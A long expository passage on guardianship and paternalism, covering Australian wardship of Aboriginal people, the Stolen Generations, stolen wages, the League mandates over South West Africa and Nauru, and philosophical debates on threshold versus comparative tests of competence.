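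Officials judged people's need for care largely by how closely they lived like white people. The Administrator's secretary suggested asking whether a person ate with a knife and fork. Alice Fejo, a returned soldier's widow, asked to stay off the register of wards. She kept a clean house, worked part-time and had very good references. Harry Giese, the Director of Welfare, still supported making her a ward because he thought she only wanted to stay off the register so she could drink, which a white widow was free to do.

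A ward could appeal to a tribunal consisting of the Territory's judge, but had to show that they did not need care. The government did not have to tell people that it had made them wards, and a member of the Territory's legislature pointed out that an appeal would be difficult from the middle of Arnhem Land. If an appeal succeeded, the Administrator could declare the person a ward again the next day. Giese recalled that nobody ever appealed.

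### Albert Namatjira

One of the six people left off the register was Albert Namatjira, an Arrernte man whose watercolours of the Central Australian ranges had made him famous. He met the Queen in 1954. But according to *Albert Namatjira* (Kleinert 2000), officials had refused him a grazing licence and he had been unable to build a house on land he bought in Alice Springs. He lived in a camp outside the town.

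Namatjira had not applied to be left off the list of wards, just as many Native Americans had not applied for the patents that ended their wardship. He could now vote and buy alcohol. Arrernte custom obliged him to share what he had, but most of his family were wards, and supplying a ward with alcohol was a crime. Western Australia also divided families by letting Aboriginal people apply for citizenship on conditions that kept them from associating with relatives. Many refused to apply, according to *Albert Namatjira and citizenship, 1958-59*.

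In 1958 a young woman died in a drunken fight at Namatjira's camp. Some months later, police charged Namatjira with letting Henoch Raberaba, a relative and fellow painter, have a bottle of rum. In October a magistrate sentenced him to six months with hard labour, the minimum for a first offence. The Territory's Supreme Court reduced the sentence to three months.

Namatjira's lawyers argued in the High Court that Raberaba was not legally a ward, because nobody had examined his case or let him object before declaring him one. In *Namatjira v. Raabe* (1959), Chief Justice Dixon conceded that a law worded like this one might normally require a hearing, but decided that this one did not, partly because a ward could appeal afterwards and the status was "protective in its nature". He also reasoned that earlier laws had treated Aboriginal people the same way, and that Aboriginal people might be regarded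 "as a class" as needing care.

The right of appeal was of little use to people who did not know they had it. By relying on the needs of a class, Dixon also defeated the main argument for Hasluck's law, which was that it would judge people individually. The court upheld a single declaration covering more than 15,000 people.

Alice Springs gaol separated wards from other prisoners. Its chief warder recalled asking Namatjira which section he wanted, and said Namatjira pointed to the Aboriginal one. After a public outcry, Namatjira served two months, from March to May 1959, at the Papunya settlement instead of in prison. He died of heart failure that August, aged 57.

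### The Stolen Generations

Protection laws let officials remove an Aboriginal child by signing an order, whereas to take a white child they had to prove neglect to a court. In Queensland and Western Australia, settlements commonly moved children into dormitories at about four and sent them out to work at about fourteen. Many girls became domestic servants. If one became pregnant, she went back to the settlement to have the baby, and officials later removed her child too.

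Some officials had aims beyond obtaining cheap servants. A. O. Neville, Western Australia's Chief Protector, expected Aboriginal people of full descent to die out and planned to "absorb the half-castes into the white population". In 1937 a national conference of officials adopted absorption as its aim for people of mixed descent. From the 1940s, states increasingly used ordinary child welfare law to remove Aboriginal children, which required a finding of neglect. But courts often treated poverty as neglect, and until 1966 governments denied many Aboriginal families the benefits that helped poor white parents keep their children.

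The 1997 report *Bringing Them Home* concluded that between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children had been forcibly removed between 1910 and 1970. The political scientist Robert Manne, who regards the removals as a grave wrong, called the upper figure "certainly wrong". He preferred the figure of one in ten from a 1994 Bureau of Statistics survey, which he took to mean 20,000 to 25,000 children. The writer Keith Windschuttle put the total at about 8,250, and argued that most removals were for the child's welfare and that there were no Stolen Generations.

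In *Windschuttle, again*, Ashenden (2010) objects that Windschuttle took former patrol officers' word for their own conduct and ignored how little a parent's permission might mean when families knew how much power officials had. The 1994 survey's figure of one in ten is probably the best of these, though the survey could not reach anyone who had already died. Government publications still use the higher figure. The official statistics agency's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Stolen Generations* puts the share at up to a third.

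### Kruger, Cubillo and Trevorrow

In 1995 Alec Kruger and seven others challenged the Northern Territory's 1918 ordinance in the High Court. Officials in the Territory had taken all eight from their families between 1925 and 1944. A mother whose child had been taken joined the case. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that only a court could order the children's detention, that the ordinance infringed freedom of religion and that it authorised genocide. The judges upheld the ordinance in *Kruger v. Commonwealth* in July 1997, two months after *Bringing Them Home* had called the removals genocide.

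The ordinance allowed the Chief Protector to take custody of an Aboriginal person if he thought it "necessary or desirable in the interests of the aboriginal". The judges relied on those words to hold that detention was for the person's welfare and not a punishment, so it did not need a court's order. They also held that a power to act in the interests of a group's members did not authorise genocide, which requires an intention to destroy the group.

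Pennsylvania's judges had reasoned in much the same way about Mary Ann Crouse's confinement. The weakness in the argument about genocide is that an official could sincerely believe that a child would be better off among white people and also want Aboriginal society to disappear, as Neville apparently did. Storey (1998) raised this problem in *Kruger v The Commonwealth* by asking whether genocide requires malice.

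*Kruger* settled only that the ordinance was valid, so people could still sue over how officials had used it, as Lorna Cubillo and Peter Gunner did. In 1947, when Cubillo was eight, a patrol officer and a missionary took her and fifteen other children from a mission near Tennant Creek to a home in Darwin, 700 miles away. Gunner was removed in 1956. Their cases took 106 days of hearings. Cubillo had to show that her family had not consented to her removal, but many witnesses were dead and many documents had disappeared. The judge accepted that she had an arguable case of false imprisonment against the mission body and some of the individuals involved, but she had sued the federal government, and she lost in 2000.

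On Christmas Day 1957, neighbours drove thirteen-month-old Bruce Trevorrow to hospital in Adelaide with stomach pains. South Australia's Aborigines Protection Board gave him to a white foster family without telling his parents. When his mother wrote to ask when he was coming home, the Board replied that the doctors still needed to keep him. He did not see her again until he was about ten. In August 2007 Justice Gray of the state's Supreme Court awarded him $525,000. An appeal court upheld most of the judgment in 2010, after Trevorrow had died.

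The South Australian Board had no legal power to take Trevorrow as it did, and its own lawyers had warned it of the limits on its powers. In the Territory, a statute allowed the Chief Protector to act on little more than his own opinion. His wider powers made him much harder to sue, although a child taken by either suffered the same loss.

Governments have since paid compensation without first losing in court. A class action for Northern Territory survivors and their families ended in a $50.45 million settlement, which a court approved in 2023 (Croft, 2023, *Landmark Stolen Generations settlement approved by Supreme Court*). The federal government also set up a separate redress scheme for survivors from the territories. Cubillo never won damages, but she was in the gallery of Parliament in 2008 when the government apologised to the Stolen Generations.

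### Wages

"Stolen wages" refers to two practices. In Queensland, employers paid part of many Aboriginal workers' wages to a protector, who held it in an account that the worker could not use without permission. Some workers never received the money. In the Northern Territory, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Settlement reached in NT historical wages class action* acknowledges, federal law allowed employers to pay Aboriginal workers far less than others for the same work, and sometimes no money. The Director had a duty to look after a ward's property, but this did not help a stockman who was paid in rations.

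Cattle stations gained most from the low pay, but taxpayers have funded the legal settlements. Queensland agreed to pay $190 million in 2019 and Western Australia $165 million in 2023. In 2024 the federal government agreed to pay up to $202 million for work in the Northern Territory between 1933 and 1971 (all figures from AAP's *'Shameful' theft of Indigenous pay finally to be repaid*). The minister for Indigenous Australians, Malarndirri McCarthy, apologised for the laws that had denied "my people" fair pay.

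Giese and Hasluck both defended their record. *Director of Welfare, 1954-70*, a page on a website about Giese, quotes claims of "gigantic strides" in education and describes progress in nutrition, disease control and housing. The progress was probably real, since the government had spent so little before. But a government can build schools and clinics without becoming the legal guardian of the people who use them.

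### How wardship ended

The Australian House of Representatives' *Report from the Select Committee on Voting Rights of Aborigines* (1961) found that all but 89 of the approximately 17,000 Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory were wards. Queensland classed 10,284 people of full descent as "controlled" and 1,080 as not.

Some people could already vote but did not know it. In 1945 the federal electoral office tried to tell residents of Queensland's Cherbourg settlement about their rights, but the state would not let the superintendent say which of them qualified. Service in their own wartime regiment had entitled 659 Torres Strait Islanders to vote, but only 57 had enrolled.

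The committee recommended the vote for everyone. It rejected tests of literacy, housing or savings because no other Australian had to pass them. It also argued that it was better to give some people a right before they could fully use it than to deny it to others who clearly could. Hasluck's officials had made the opposite choice when they put borderline cases on the register.

Parliament passed the voting reform in 1962, and Western Australia and the Northern Territory soon changed their voting rules too. Queensland did not do so until 1965. In the Territory, the change also undermined wardship, because the Welfare Ordinance exempted anyone entitled to vote. A new ordinance with far fewer restrictions replaced it on 15 September 1964.

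In 1967 almost 91% of voters voted to change the constitution so that the federal parliament could make laws for Aboriginal people in the states. By 1972 every state and territory had repealed its special laws on removing Indigenous children, though removals continued under general welfare law. Aboriginal legal services then began to represent families in these cases, and the Australian Human Rights Commission reports that removals fell immediately. New South Wales had required court approval for removals since 1940, but this had done little to protect parents who came to court without a lawyer.

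## Peoples under international trusteeship: South West Africa and Nauru

Australia governed Nauru, a Pacific island of about eight square miles, for the League of Nations and later the United Nations, while its officials were guardians of Aboriginal people at home. South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, for the League. Both governments had to report to an international body on how they treated the inhabitants. Neither Australia nor the United States had to make such reports about the indigenous peoples within its own borders.

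### The "sacred trust"

At the end of the First World War, the victors held Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. Australia and South Africa wanted to annex the territories they had captured, but the American president, Woodrow Wilson, objected. The compromise was Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations. Article 22 described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilization". It put them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", which would govern under a League mandate.

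Article 22 created three classes of territory, later known as A, B and C mandates. It provisionally recognised some former Ottoman communities as independent nations that needed only advice "until such time as they are able to stand alone". In Central Africa the governing power, called the mandatory, ruled directly but had to suppress abuses such as the slave trade. South West Africa and some Pacific islands were in the lowest class, and the mandatory could govern them as part of its own territory. The reasons given were mostly small populations, small size and remoteness, which have nothing to do with the inhabitants' ability to govern themselves. Article 22 mentioned an end to tutelage only for the Ottoman communities.

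These peoples came under the League's tutelage because their rulers had lost the war. Nobody tested whether the peoples could govern themselves. Ocean Island, Nauru's nearest neighbour, also had phosphate and a small Pacific population, but it belonged to Britain, so the League had no authority over it.

Each mandatory sent an annual report to the League's Council. A Permanent Mandates Commission of experts examined the report, questioned a representative of the mandatory and advised the Council. Inhabitants could petition the Commission, but only through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. The Commission did not hear petitioners in person or visit the territories. It could not give orders to a mandatory, but it could make governments explain themselves, and it published its minutes.

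### Bombs on the Bondelswarts

The Bondelswarts were a Nama people in the south of South West Africa who had lost much of their land to white settlers. They hunted with dogs, and a heavy dog tax pushed them towards working for white farmers. They refused to pay it. Mathews writes in *The Bondelswarts Rebellion Remembered* that in May 1922 the administration sent troops with field guns and four machine guns against 1,400 men, women and children. South Africa's prime minister, Jan Smuts, who had helped design the mandates system, sent two aircraft. The Daily Maverick reports that they bombed the village at Guruchas on 29 May. The campaign killed about a hundred people.

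In July 1922 a British MP told the House of Commons that one plane had dropped 40 bombs and fired 2,000 rounds at a group of 500 people. Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, replied that South Africa held the mandate (Hansard, 1922).

The Mandates Commission took up the case in 1923. It relied on documents from the South African government and questioned a South African official, but heard from none of the Bondelswarts. Its members criticised the administration but disagreed on how much blame it deserved, and the League imposed no penalty. *High Treason* (Gordon, 2022) lists the other official accounts of the killings, which came from the territory's administrator, a commission of inquiry and debates in the South African parliament.

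This protection was poor, but it was more than people inside South Africa had. In 1921 South African police had killed more than 160 members of a religious sect at Bulhoek, in the Cape, and no international body had the right to ask the government to explain the killings.

### South Africa keeps the territory

When the League dissolved in 1946, the UN set up a trusteeship system to replace the mandates. South Africa refused to join it and asked to annex South West Africa instead, saying that most of the inhabitants agreed. The General Assembly rejected the request. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa did not have to accept trusteeship, but that the mandate continued and the UN now supervised it. In 1956 the Court advised that a UN committee could hear petitioners in person, which the League had never done.

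By then South Africa was applying apartheid, its system of racial segregation, in the territory. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa for breaking its duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being. In 1962 the Court decided, by eight votes to seven, that it could hear the case. In July 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and their president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to dismiss the case. The majority held that South Africa had owed its duties to the League as a body, so individual members had no legal right to complain about how the inhabitants were treated.

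Article 22 gives this reading some support, since it required mandatories to report to the League's Council rather than to each member. But the League no longer existed. Only states can sue in the Court, so neither the UN nor the inhabitants could bring a case. South Africa therefore had duties as a guardian that nobody could enforce in court.

In October 1966 the General Assembly declared South Africa's mandate over South West Africa ended. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it had to withdraw. The opinion did not bind South Africa, which stayed and kept fighting the independence movement SWAPO. In 1988 it agreed to leave as part of a settlement that also removed Cuban troops from Angola, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990. War and diplomacy ended South African rule more directly than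 the opinion did, but the opinion still mattered because the Court had told other states not to recognise South Africa's authority there. Black South Africans lived under much the same laws but had no such ruling to cite.

### Nauru's phosphate

Nauru's phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser, was among the richest in the world. In May 1919 the Australian cabinet cabled its prime minister at the peace conference that Nauru was "the one island whose receipts exceed its expenditure". The economist Helen Hughes quotes the cable in a study attached to the United Nations' *Report on Nauru* (1965).

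In July 1919, Australia, Britain and New Zealand agreed to buy out the company that mined Nauru's phosphate and to run the mines through three British Phosphate Commissioners, one for each government. The governments would share the phosphate in fixed proportions and buy it at about the cost of production. The League did not settle the terms of the mandate until December 1920, so the trustees had divided the ward's property before accepting their duties. Australia appointed every administrator of the island until independence.

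By June 1964 miners had removed 33 million tons of phosphate, nearly all of it under the Commissioners. Hughes found that the export price had generally been between a third and a half of the open-market price. The difference largely benefited Australian and New Zealand farmers, who got cheap fertiliser. The Commissioners maintained that the Nauruans had no legal right to royalties and that the payments were an act of generosity.

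The Nauruans compared their payments with those on Ocean Island, where the same Commissioners mined. The amounts below are in shillings and pence, with twelve pence to the shilling.

| Payments per ton, about 1964 | Nauru | Ocean Island |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties to landowners and community funds | 3s 8d | 2s 8d |
| Payment to the administration | about 11s | 23s |
| Total | about 14s 8d | 25s 8d |

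The comparison shows that the Commissioners could afford to pay much more, but Ocean Island's people did not get the difference, because most of the 25s 8d supported the British colony to which their island belonged.

Nauru later set out its losses in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1989) at the International Court of Justice. By its figures, royalties averaged 5.9% of the value of exports between 1948 and 1965. If the market price was two to three times the export price, the Nauruans received only about 2 to 3% of what their phosphate was worth. Nauru estimated its total loss from the low prices at about A$335 million in 1987 money. It called this estimate provisional, and it made these claims as a party to the case.

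In return, the Nauruans got free schools and medical care, funded by phosphate. Nobody paid tax, and the UN mission that visited in 1965 found almost no poverty. But a UN mission in 1962 had called the island "a false paradise". Mining left a wasteland of coral pinnacles up to 15 metres high, and the 1965 mission expected the phosphate to run out in about thirty years.

In 1960 the three governments proposed to resettle the Nauruans as citizens of Australia, New Zealand or Britain. The Nauruans' elected council refused because they wanted to remain a people. Paul Hasluck, one of the ministers they dealt with, was also responsible for the wards of the Northern Territory. Australia then offered the Nauruans Curtis Island, off Queensland, at an estimated cost of £10 million, but would not give up sovereignty over it. In 1964 the Nauruans decided to stay where they were and asked the governments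 to restore the mined land.

### Preparedness as a pretext

On 14 December 1960, the day before the Nauruan council formally rejected resettlement, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514 on independence for colonial peoples. The vote was 89 to 0, with nine abstentions, including Australia, Britain, South Africa and the United States. The resolution declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

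This reversed the reasoning of Article 22 and of Mill's exception for "backward" societies. The right to independence no longer depended on proof that a people could govern itself well. Under the old test, the ruler usually judged whether a people was ready, but it had a reason to say no and controlled most of what would make them ready. The 1962 mission found Nauru's leaders badly prepared and blamed this partly on the "protective and authoritarian attitude of the Administration". The Nauruans had been asking since 1959 for a legislative council, where they could have gained experience. In 1964 they learned that Australia had tied the request to resettlement.

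What a competence test for a people would measure is also hard to define. A judge can ask Ruth about her bills, but a people has no single mind to examine, so the assessor has to use literacy rates or an opinion of its leaders and then apply the result to everyone.

The resolution ruled out delaying independence for lack of preparation, even though unprepared governments can fail and their people suffer for it. When Belgium left the Congo in June 1960, the country had very few university graduates, and the army mutinied within days. That was a disaster, but Belgium had run the schools that produced so few graduates. If lack of preparation justified staying, a colonial power could have kept its colonies by neglecting them. The resolution did not rule out teachers, money or advice from abroad.

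The 1965 UN mission's instructions cited Resolution 1514, but its members still considered whether Nauru's leaders were capable of running the island's affairs, and decided that they were. The Nauruans also argued that they were capable, citing a literacy rate of 95%. They added that a small country would need less government than a large one, and listed hydrogen bombs among the things Nauru would not need.

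The resolution also did little for peoples such as the Navajo or the Arrernte. A companion resolution adopted the next day concerned territories geographically separate from the country that ruled them. In 1960 Australia therefore faced international pressure to free fewer than 3,000 Nauruans, but not to release some 17,000 wards in the Northern Territory.

### Buying back the island

According to Nauru's application, the islanders had no independent legal or economic advice about the phosphate until 1964. Hughes advised their delegation at that year's talks in Canberra. The Nauruans asked for the same total payment as on Ocean Island. Australia offered to raise their royalty from 3s 8d to 7s, less than half what they wanted, and they refused.

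In November 1967 the three governments agreed to sell the industry to the Nauruans. The price was $21 million plus about $2 million in interest, and by December 1968 Nauru had paid $16.75 million, as the Press's *Nauru Pays* (1968) reported. The money paid for the plant and other assets of a business that phosphate revenue had financed. Nauru also had to keep selling all its phosphate to the three governments, but now at a negotiated price. It became independent on 31 January 1968.

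The Fiji Times' *Nauru marks 50 years of phosphate ownership* reports that Nauru had the second-highest income per person in the world in the 1980s, but squandered the money and came to depend on aid and on Australia's refugee camps. This supports the argument that independence came too early, but the trustees had not saved much for the Nauruans either. In 1964, after more than fifty years of mining, the community's long-term fund held £919,210. After independence, Nauruans could at least vote out the governments that managed their money.

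### The claim against Australia

In 1989 Nauru sued Australia in the International Court of Justice over the land mined before July 1967. Australia argued that the Nauruans had given up the claim in the 1967 agreement, and that the UN had released the trustees from any further responsibility by ending the trusteeship without reservations.

In *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992), the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments, relying heavily on UN records. The Nauruans had raised the damage with a visiting mission in 1965. The General Assembly had then twice called on the trustees to restore the island, the second time "irrespective of the cost involved". In November 1967 Nauru's head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, told the UN's Trusteeship Council that his people accepted responsibility for land mined from that July but would keep seeking a "just settlement"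 for the rest. The Court held that ending the trusteeship had not ended the claim, because everyone had known about the dispute. It voted nine to four to let the main case go ahead.

The Court never ruled on whether Australia had broken its duty. In August 1993 Australia agreed to pay A$107 million, some of it over twenty years, without accepting legal responsibility. That was less than a third of what Nauru estimated it had lost from low prices. The Independent reported at the time that Australia had departed from the position it shared with Britain and New Zealand, but each of them later contributed A$12 million.

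The UN did not stop the mining or raise the price of phosphate while it supervised the island. At a public meeting in 1965, someone asked the visiting mission whether it could overrule Australia, and it could not. But because the mission and the Trusteeship Council recorded what the Nauruans told them, Australia could not later argue successfully that the claim had lapsed. Statehood mattered at least as much as these records, since Nauru could not have sued without being a state, and many colonies became states without UN trusteeship.

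The people of Ocean Island, the Banabans, had neither a state nor a trusteeship agreement. British authorities had resettled most of them in Fiji after the Second World War. In the 1970s they sued the British government in London over the royalties and the ruined land. In 1976 the judge agreed that they had been wronged, but held that the government's responsibility towards them was not a trust a court could enforce.

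## Can a competent adult become incompetent because others are more able?

Most of the guardians described so far decided badly for their wards or decided for their own benefit. A harder question is whether a guardianship would be justified if the guardian really would run an adult's affairs better, but that adult copes well enough alone.

### Two tests of competence

On a threshold test, people are competent if they have enough ability for the task, however able others are. On a comparative test, a guardian may take over whenever the gain from better decisions outweighs the loss of liberty. As inequalities:

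- **Threshold test:** the person keeps control if A ≥ T, where A is the person's ability at the task and T is the ability the task requires.
- **Comparative test:** a guardian may take over if G − P > L, where G is the expected result of the guardian's decisions, P is the expected result of the person's own, and L is what losing control costs the person.

The guardian's ability matters only in the comparative test.

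Suppose Ruth's son Martin manages $200,000 of his own retirement savings (all figures are invented). He knows that shares can fall and keeps his mortgage money out of them. Managing savings takes an ability of 60 out of 100 and Martin has 75, so he passes the threshold test. But he buys when everyone is excited and sells when he is frightened, and he earns 5% a year. A professional manager would earn 7%. After twenty years, the savings would be worth about $531,000 under Martin and $774,000 under the manager. If losing control for that long is as bad for Martin as losing $150,000, the gain of $243,000 is larger, so under the comparative test the manager takes charge.

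If the best manager available earned only 6%, the gain would be about $110,000 and Martin would keep control. So he becomes a ward because someone better can be found, even though his own ability hasn't changed.

People do make mistakes like Martin's. In *Expert Paternalism*, Blumenthal describes research in which cognitive and emotional biases led people to poor decisions about money, health and safety. Some scholars have concluded that third parties should step in. Critics reply that people would then never learn from their mistakes. This objection is weaker for someone about to retire than for a thirty-year-old, because the older person has less time to use what they learn.

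A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure L. If Martin sets the figure, he can block any guardianship by naming a high enough one, while the manager has a reason to set it low. It also isn't clear what the figure should measure. Cholbi (2016) points out that the usual definition of paternalism leaves open which of a person's capacities paternalism interferes with, and that Mill's principle suggests two competing answers. A bigger pension might compensate Martin if he loses only some freedom of action, but it may not if the manager also insults him by treating his judgment as worthless.

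The comparison also overstates the benefit of a guardian, because Martin could take the manager's advice and still make the final decisions. If he followed enough of it to earn 6.5%, he would end up with about $705,000. A guardian would then add only $69,000, and Martin would keep control even under the comparative test. This applies the reasoning behind supported decision-making to somebody with no disability.

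American guardianship law relies mainly on a threshold test. The judge had to find that Ruth could not manage her affairs, and it would not have been enough for Martin to show that he was better with money.

### Schrag's search for a line

A threshold test of competence only works if a threshold exists, but in 1977 the philosopher Francis Schrag looked for one between children and adults and concluded that there wasn't one.

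He began with a report by an eighteenth-century explorer, Sicnarf Garhcs, on a society called the Namuh. One class, the T's, makes every choice for another, the D's, and sometimes hurts them. The T's say they do this out of love, since the D's cannot choose what is best for themselves, and that the D's will eventually be "ogtel", or emancipated. Garhcs notices real affection between the classes, but in two months he sees only one emancipation, of a D who already looked much like a T.

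Schrag expected his readers to condemn the Namuh, and then revealed that he had been describing human society. The T's are adults and the D's are children. "Namuh" is "human" spelled backwards, and the explorer's name is Schrag's own. The story is slightly unfair because it leaves out that every T was once a D, which is one of the better safeguards children have. But it makes the point that philosophers who consider freedom inviolable, including Mill, accept paternalism for everyone for about the first quarter of life.

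Schrag tried several differences between children and adults that might justify such different treatment. He wanted one that was reasonably clear, affected whether somebody needed a guardian, and appeared near the usual age of majority, which he took to be twenty-one.

| Proposed difference | Schrag's objection |
|---|---|
| Walking and talking | Most children have the basics by the age of six. |
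| Puberty | The age is about right, but being able to reproduce has nothing to do with needing a guardian. |
| Rationality in the ordinary sense | It matters, but it grows so gradually that the line could as well go at eleven or thirty-one. |
| Formal reasoning, as the psychologist Jean Piaget tested it | Some people who pass cannot act on their conclusions, and many adults may never pass. |
| Supporting oneself | A child model can earn a living, and many ill or unemployed adults cannot. |

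Schrag argued that no age, even an approximate one, marks the change from child to adult in the way that dawn marks the change from night to day. Later research weakens this claim, since Icenogle and colleagues found that reasoning capacity levelled off at about sixteen in ten of the eleven countries they studied. But a plateau shows only when ability stops growing, not whether people who have reached it are able enough to count as competent.

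### How much ability is enough?

Den Hartogh (2015) argues in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that measuring ability cannot by itself settle whether someone is competent. If self-government were all that mattered, anyone who could tell the options apart and choose between them would qualify, including many young children. The law requires more because it also aims to prevent harm. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore already decided how much loss of control is justified to prevent a given amount of harm.

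Health professionals often make this trade-off case by case, requiring more ability for riskier decisions. A patient may be able enough to choose between two painkillers but not to decide about a life-saving operation. Some go further and treat the same patient as competent to accept the operation but incompetent to refuse it, as English courts have in effect done with teenagers. Den Hartogh rejects this, on the grounds that someone who lacks the authority to refuse also lacks the authority to accept. In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, Culver and Gert argue that competence shouldn't be decisive. They think it is sometimes right to overrule a competent patient's refusal, and that incompetence alone doesn't justify overruling anyone.

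The threshold test is therefore less independent of the comparative test than it first appears, since both involve weighing welfare against liberty. They still differ in practice, because once the law has set a threshold of 60, Martin doesn't have to defend his control of his savings whenever a better manager appears.

Den Hartogh also considers letting people decide for themselves only where they judge their own interests more reliably than others would. He rejects this standard, which is close to a comparative test, because it would let others take over whenever they felt sure that someone was making a harmful choice. He would also count the effect on the person's self-respect and on their trust in the people overruling them. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, likewise want to respect the decisions of people with marginal autonomy while still protecting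 them from harm.

### A world too complicated for most adults

If children are wards because they would choose badly, then adults are free only because they choose fairly well. Schrag worried that adults might stop choosing well enough. He imagined a more complex world in which a few far-sighted people could tell that everyone else would regret their decisions about diet, family size or natural resources twenty years later. Parents make a child go to school for the same kind of reason. He added that adults already need a doctor's permission to buy powerful drugs.

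Schrag looked for a principle that would allow paternalism towards children but rule it out in this future. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had proposed restricting people's freedom only when this would preserve a wider range of freedom for them later, but that could justify banning rich food now so that people have more options after sixty. Another possibility was to treat freedom as absolute once a person has enough experience. But the only reason for denying freedom to the inexperienced is the risk of disastrous choices, and in a complicated enough world most adults might run the same risk.

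However, a complicated world doesn't always require complicated decisions. Glod, in *Soft Paternalism*, observes that few passengers know how a jet engine works, yet most fly without worrying that it will fall apart. They need to know only that flying is safe, and for that they rely on the airline's reputation, as shoppers rely on safety seals and brand names. People who are harmed can also sue. This reply works when someone trustworthy has checked the product, but it helps less with decisions that nobody can certify as safe, such as how many children to have.

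In the end, Schrag kept a firm line between children and adults, although he did not think human development supported one. He saw no reason to believe that most adults misjudge their own interests, or that society could find benevolent guardians for those who do. Guardians of adults would lack a parent's natural sympathy, and he thought past experience made it almost certain that they would turn to "the vilest exploitation". The line also affects how people treat one another, so giving it up might make paternalism more likely. He compared belief in the line to the "noble lie" that the rulers of Plato's ideal city tell the masses, except that everybody would believe this one for their own good. He was less committed to where the line should fall, and thought there was a good case for fourteen or fifteen.

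The history of the Osage guardianships supports his low opinion of guardians. But his argument depends on that opinion, so it would be much weaker against a guardian who was reliably kind and competent. His line is also less firm than he suggests, because the law already makes wards of adults like Ruth.

### Wikler's enhanced majority

In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitles people of normal intelligence to restrict adults with mild intellectual disabilities. If they may do so simply because they are more intelligent, then very gifted people should be entitled to restrict people of normal intelligence.

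Wikler returned to the problem in a 2009 chapter, which Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) summarise in their introduction to the same book, *Human Enhancement Ethics*. He accepts that people differ in ability, and notes that belief in equal civil rights has never required them to be equally clever. He supposes that cognitive enhancement, for example through drugs or genetic changes, produces a large population as far above normal intelligence as normal people are above those whom courts now find incompetent. Courts bar some of those they find incompetent from voting, managing money or moving about freely. Wikler asks whether the enhanced could rightly restrict everyone else in the same ways.

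Normal people could become incompetent on what Wikler calls a relativistic view, which is close to the comparative test. They seem safe under the threshold view, because someone with enough intelligence to run a life does not need more. Wikler still tentatively answers yes, and suggests that people with enhanced intelligence might even have a duty to treat normal people paternalistically, at least in some circumstances.

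His argument also works in reverse, since readers who cannot accept becoming wards of the enhanced have a reason to doubt the restrictions they now place on people with mild disabilities. The UN disability committee, which rejects all such restrictions, would welcome that conclusion. But it does not extend to someone who cannot understand a decision at all, because a threshold low enough to protect Martin and Nora would still exclude a person in a coma.

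### Who decides what a competent person must be able to do?

The threshold view protects normal people only if the threshold stays the same. But the ability a task requires depends on how society has arranged the task. If an enhanced majority designed pensions, contracts and tax forms for its own use, managing savings might require an ability of 80 instead of 60. Martin, whose ability would still be 75, would then have become incompetent because other people were more able, even though the law had never compared him with anyone.

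The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that people count as disabled partly because of the form of cooperation their society has adopted. He compares this to choosing a card game for a group that includes a small child. Bridge would shut the child out, while a simpler game would let everyone play but be less fun for the adults. The adults usually choose the game, just as the most able people have the most influence over what a society demands of everyone.

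An Osage who had managed well in the Osage language could fail to get a certificate of competency because newcomers had changed the language of business.

Simpler systems are not always better, though. A society that kept its medicine simple enough for every patient to follow would let many of them die. Buchanan accepts that able people have a legitimate interest in a productive society, which has to be weighed against other people's interest in being able to take part. Balancing the two would often mean keeping the complicated system but making it easier to use, as airlines do for passengers. If the enhanced could do this at little expense but appointed guardians instead, they would be using guardianship to solve a problem they had created.

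Buchanan also argues that enhancement could not give anyone a higher moral status than ordinary people, because everyone who counts as a person has the same status. Some philosophers disagree and think there could be a higher status that ordinary people can't describe. Whoever is right, equal status would not prevent wardship, since Ruth is as much a person as her guardian and still can't sell her house.

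### The classical liberal reply

Classical liberals and libertarians object both to letting ability determine who is free and to the people who would measure it. Glod considers a proposal to give supervisors to people of low intelligence who have trouble following a diet or taking their medicine. Many clever people also eat badly and skip their pills, because they dislike the food in the diet or the side effects of the medicine. So a supervisor may assume that a person has misunderstood the advice when that person doesn't want to follow it. Similarly, Martin's manager may know more about shares than Martin does but not know what Martin wants the money for.

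Glod also explains why he would restrict children but not adults of low intelligence. Age is easy to check, whereas people would argue about who sets any intelligence test and what it measures. Adults have also had time to find out what they value. He expects agencies and firms paid to supervise people would try to raise the standard for competence until people of normal intelligence counted as needing supervision too. This is another way Martin could fall below the threshold without changing.

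These are good objections to a guardian who replaces the ward's aims, but they are weaker when the guardian can see a danger that the ward would certainly want to avoid. Glod accepts Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. A bystander may stop him long enough to warn him, and must then let him decide. But the example assumes that the man can understand the warning. If the enhanced saw a danger that no ordinary person could understand, they could stop Martin at the bridge but could never give him the information that would entitle him to go on, so the temporary stop might become permanent.

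Den Hartogh describes something similar in people with dementia. A carer who stops a woman with dementia from cooking may be able to justify this to other people but not to her. She feels only that nobody respects her wishes. Most normal people would presumably feel much the same if the enhanced restricted their choices.

Martin could decide to trust the enhanced, as he trusts aircraft engineers. If they had a long record of being right about bridges, he would be foolish to ignore them. But he can stop flying with an airline he no longer trusts, and a ward has no such choice.

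### Estlund on knowing better

Estlund (2019) thinks, in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, that knowing better does not by itself give someone the right to take charge, in private life or in government. But he doubts that this holds without limit. His exception, the "competence gap proviso", requires that the person's ability be below some minimum and that interference prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. In the notation used above, a guardian may take over only if A < T and G − P is large enough.

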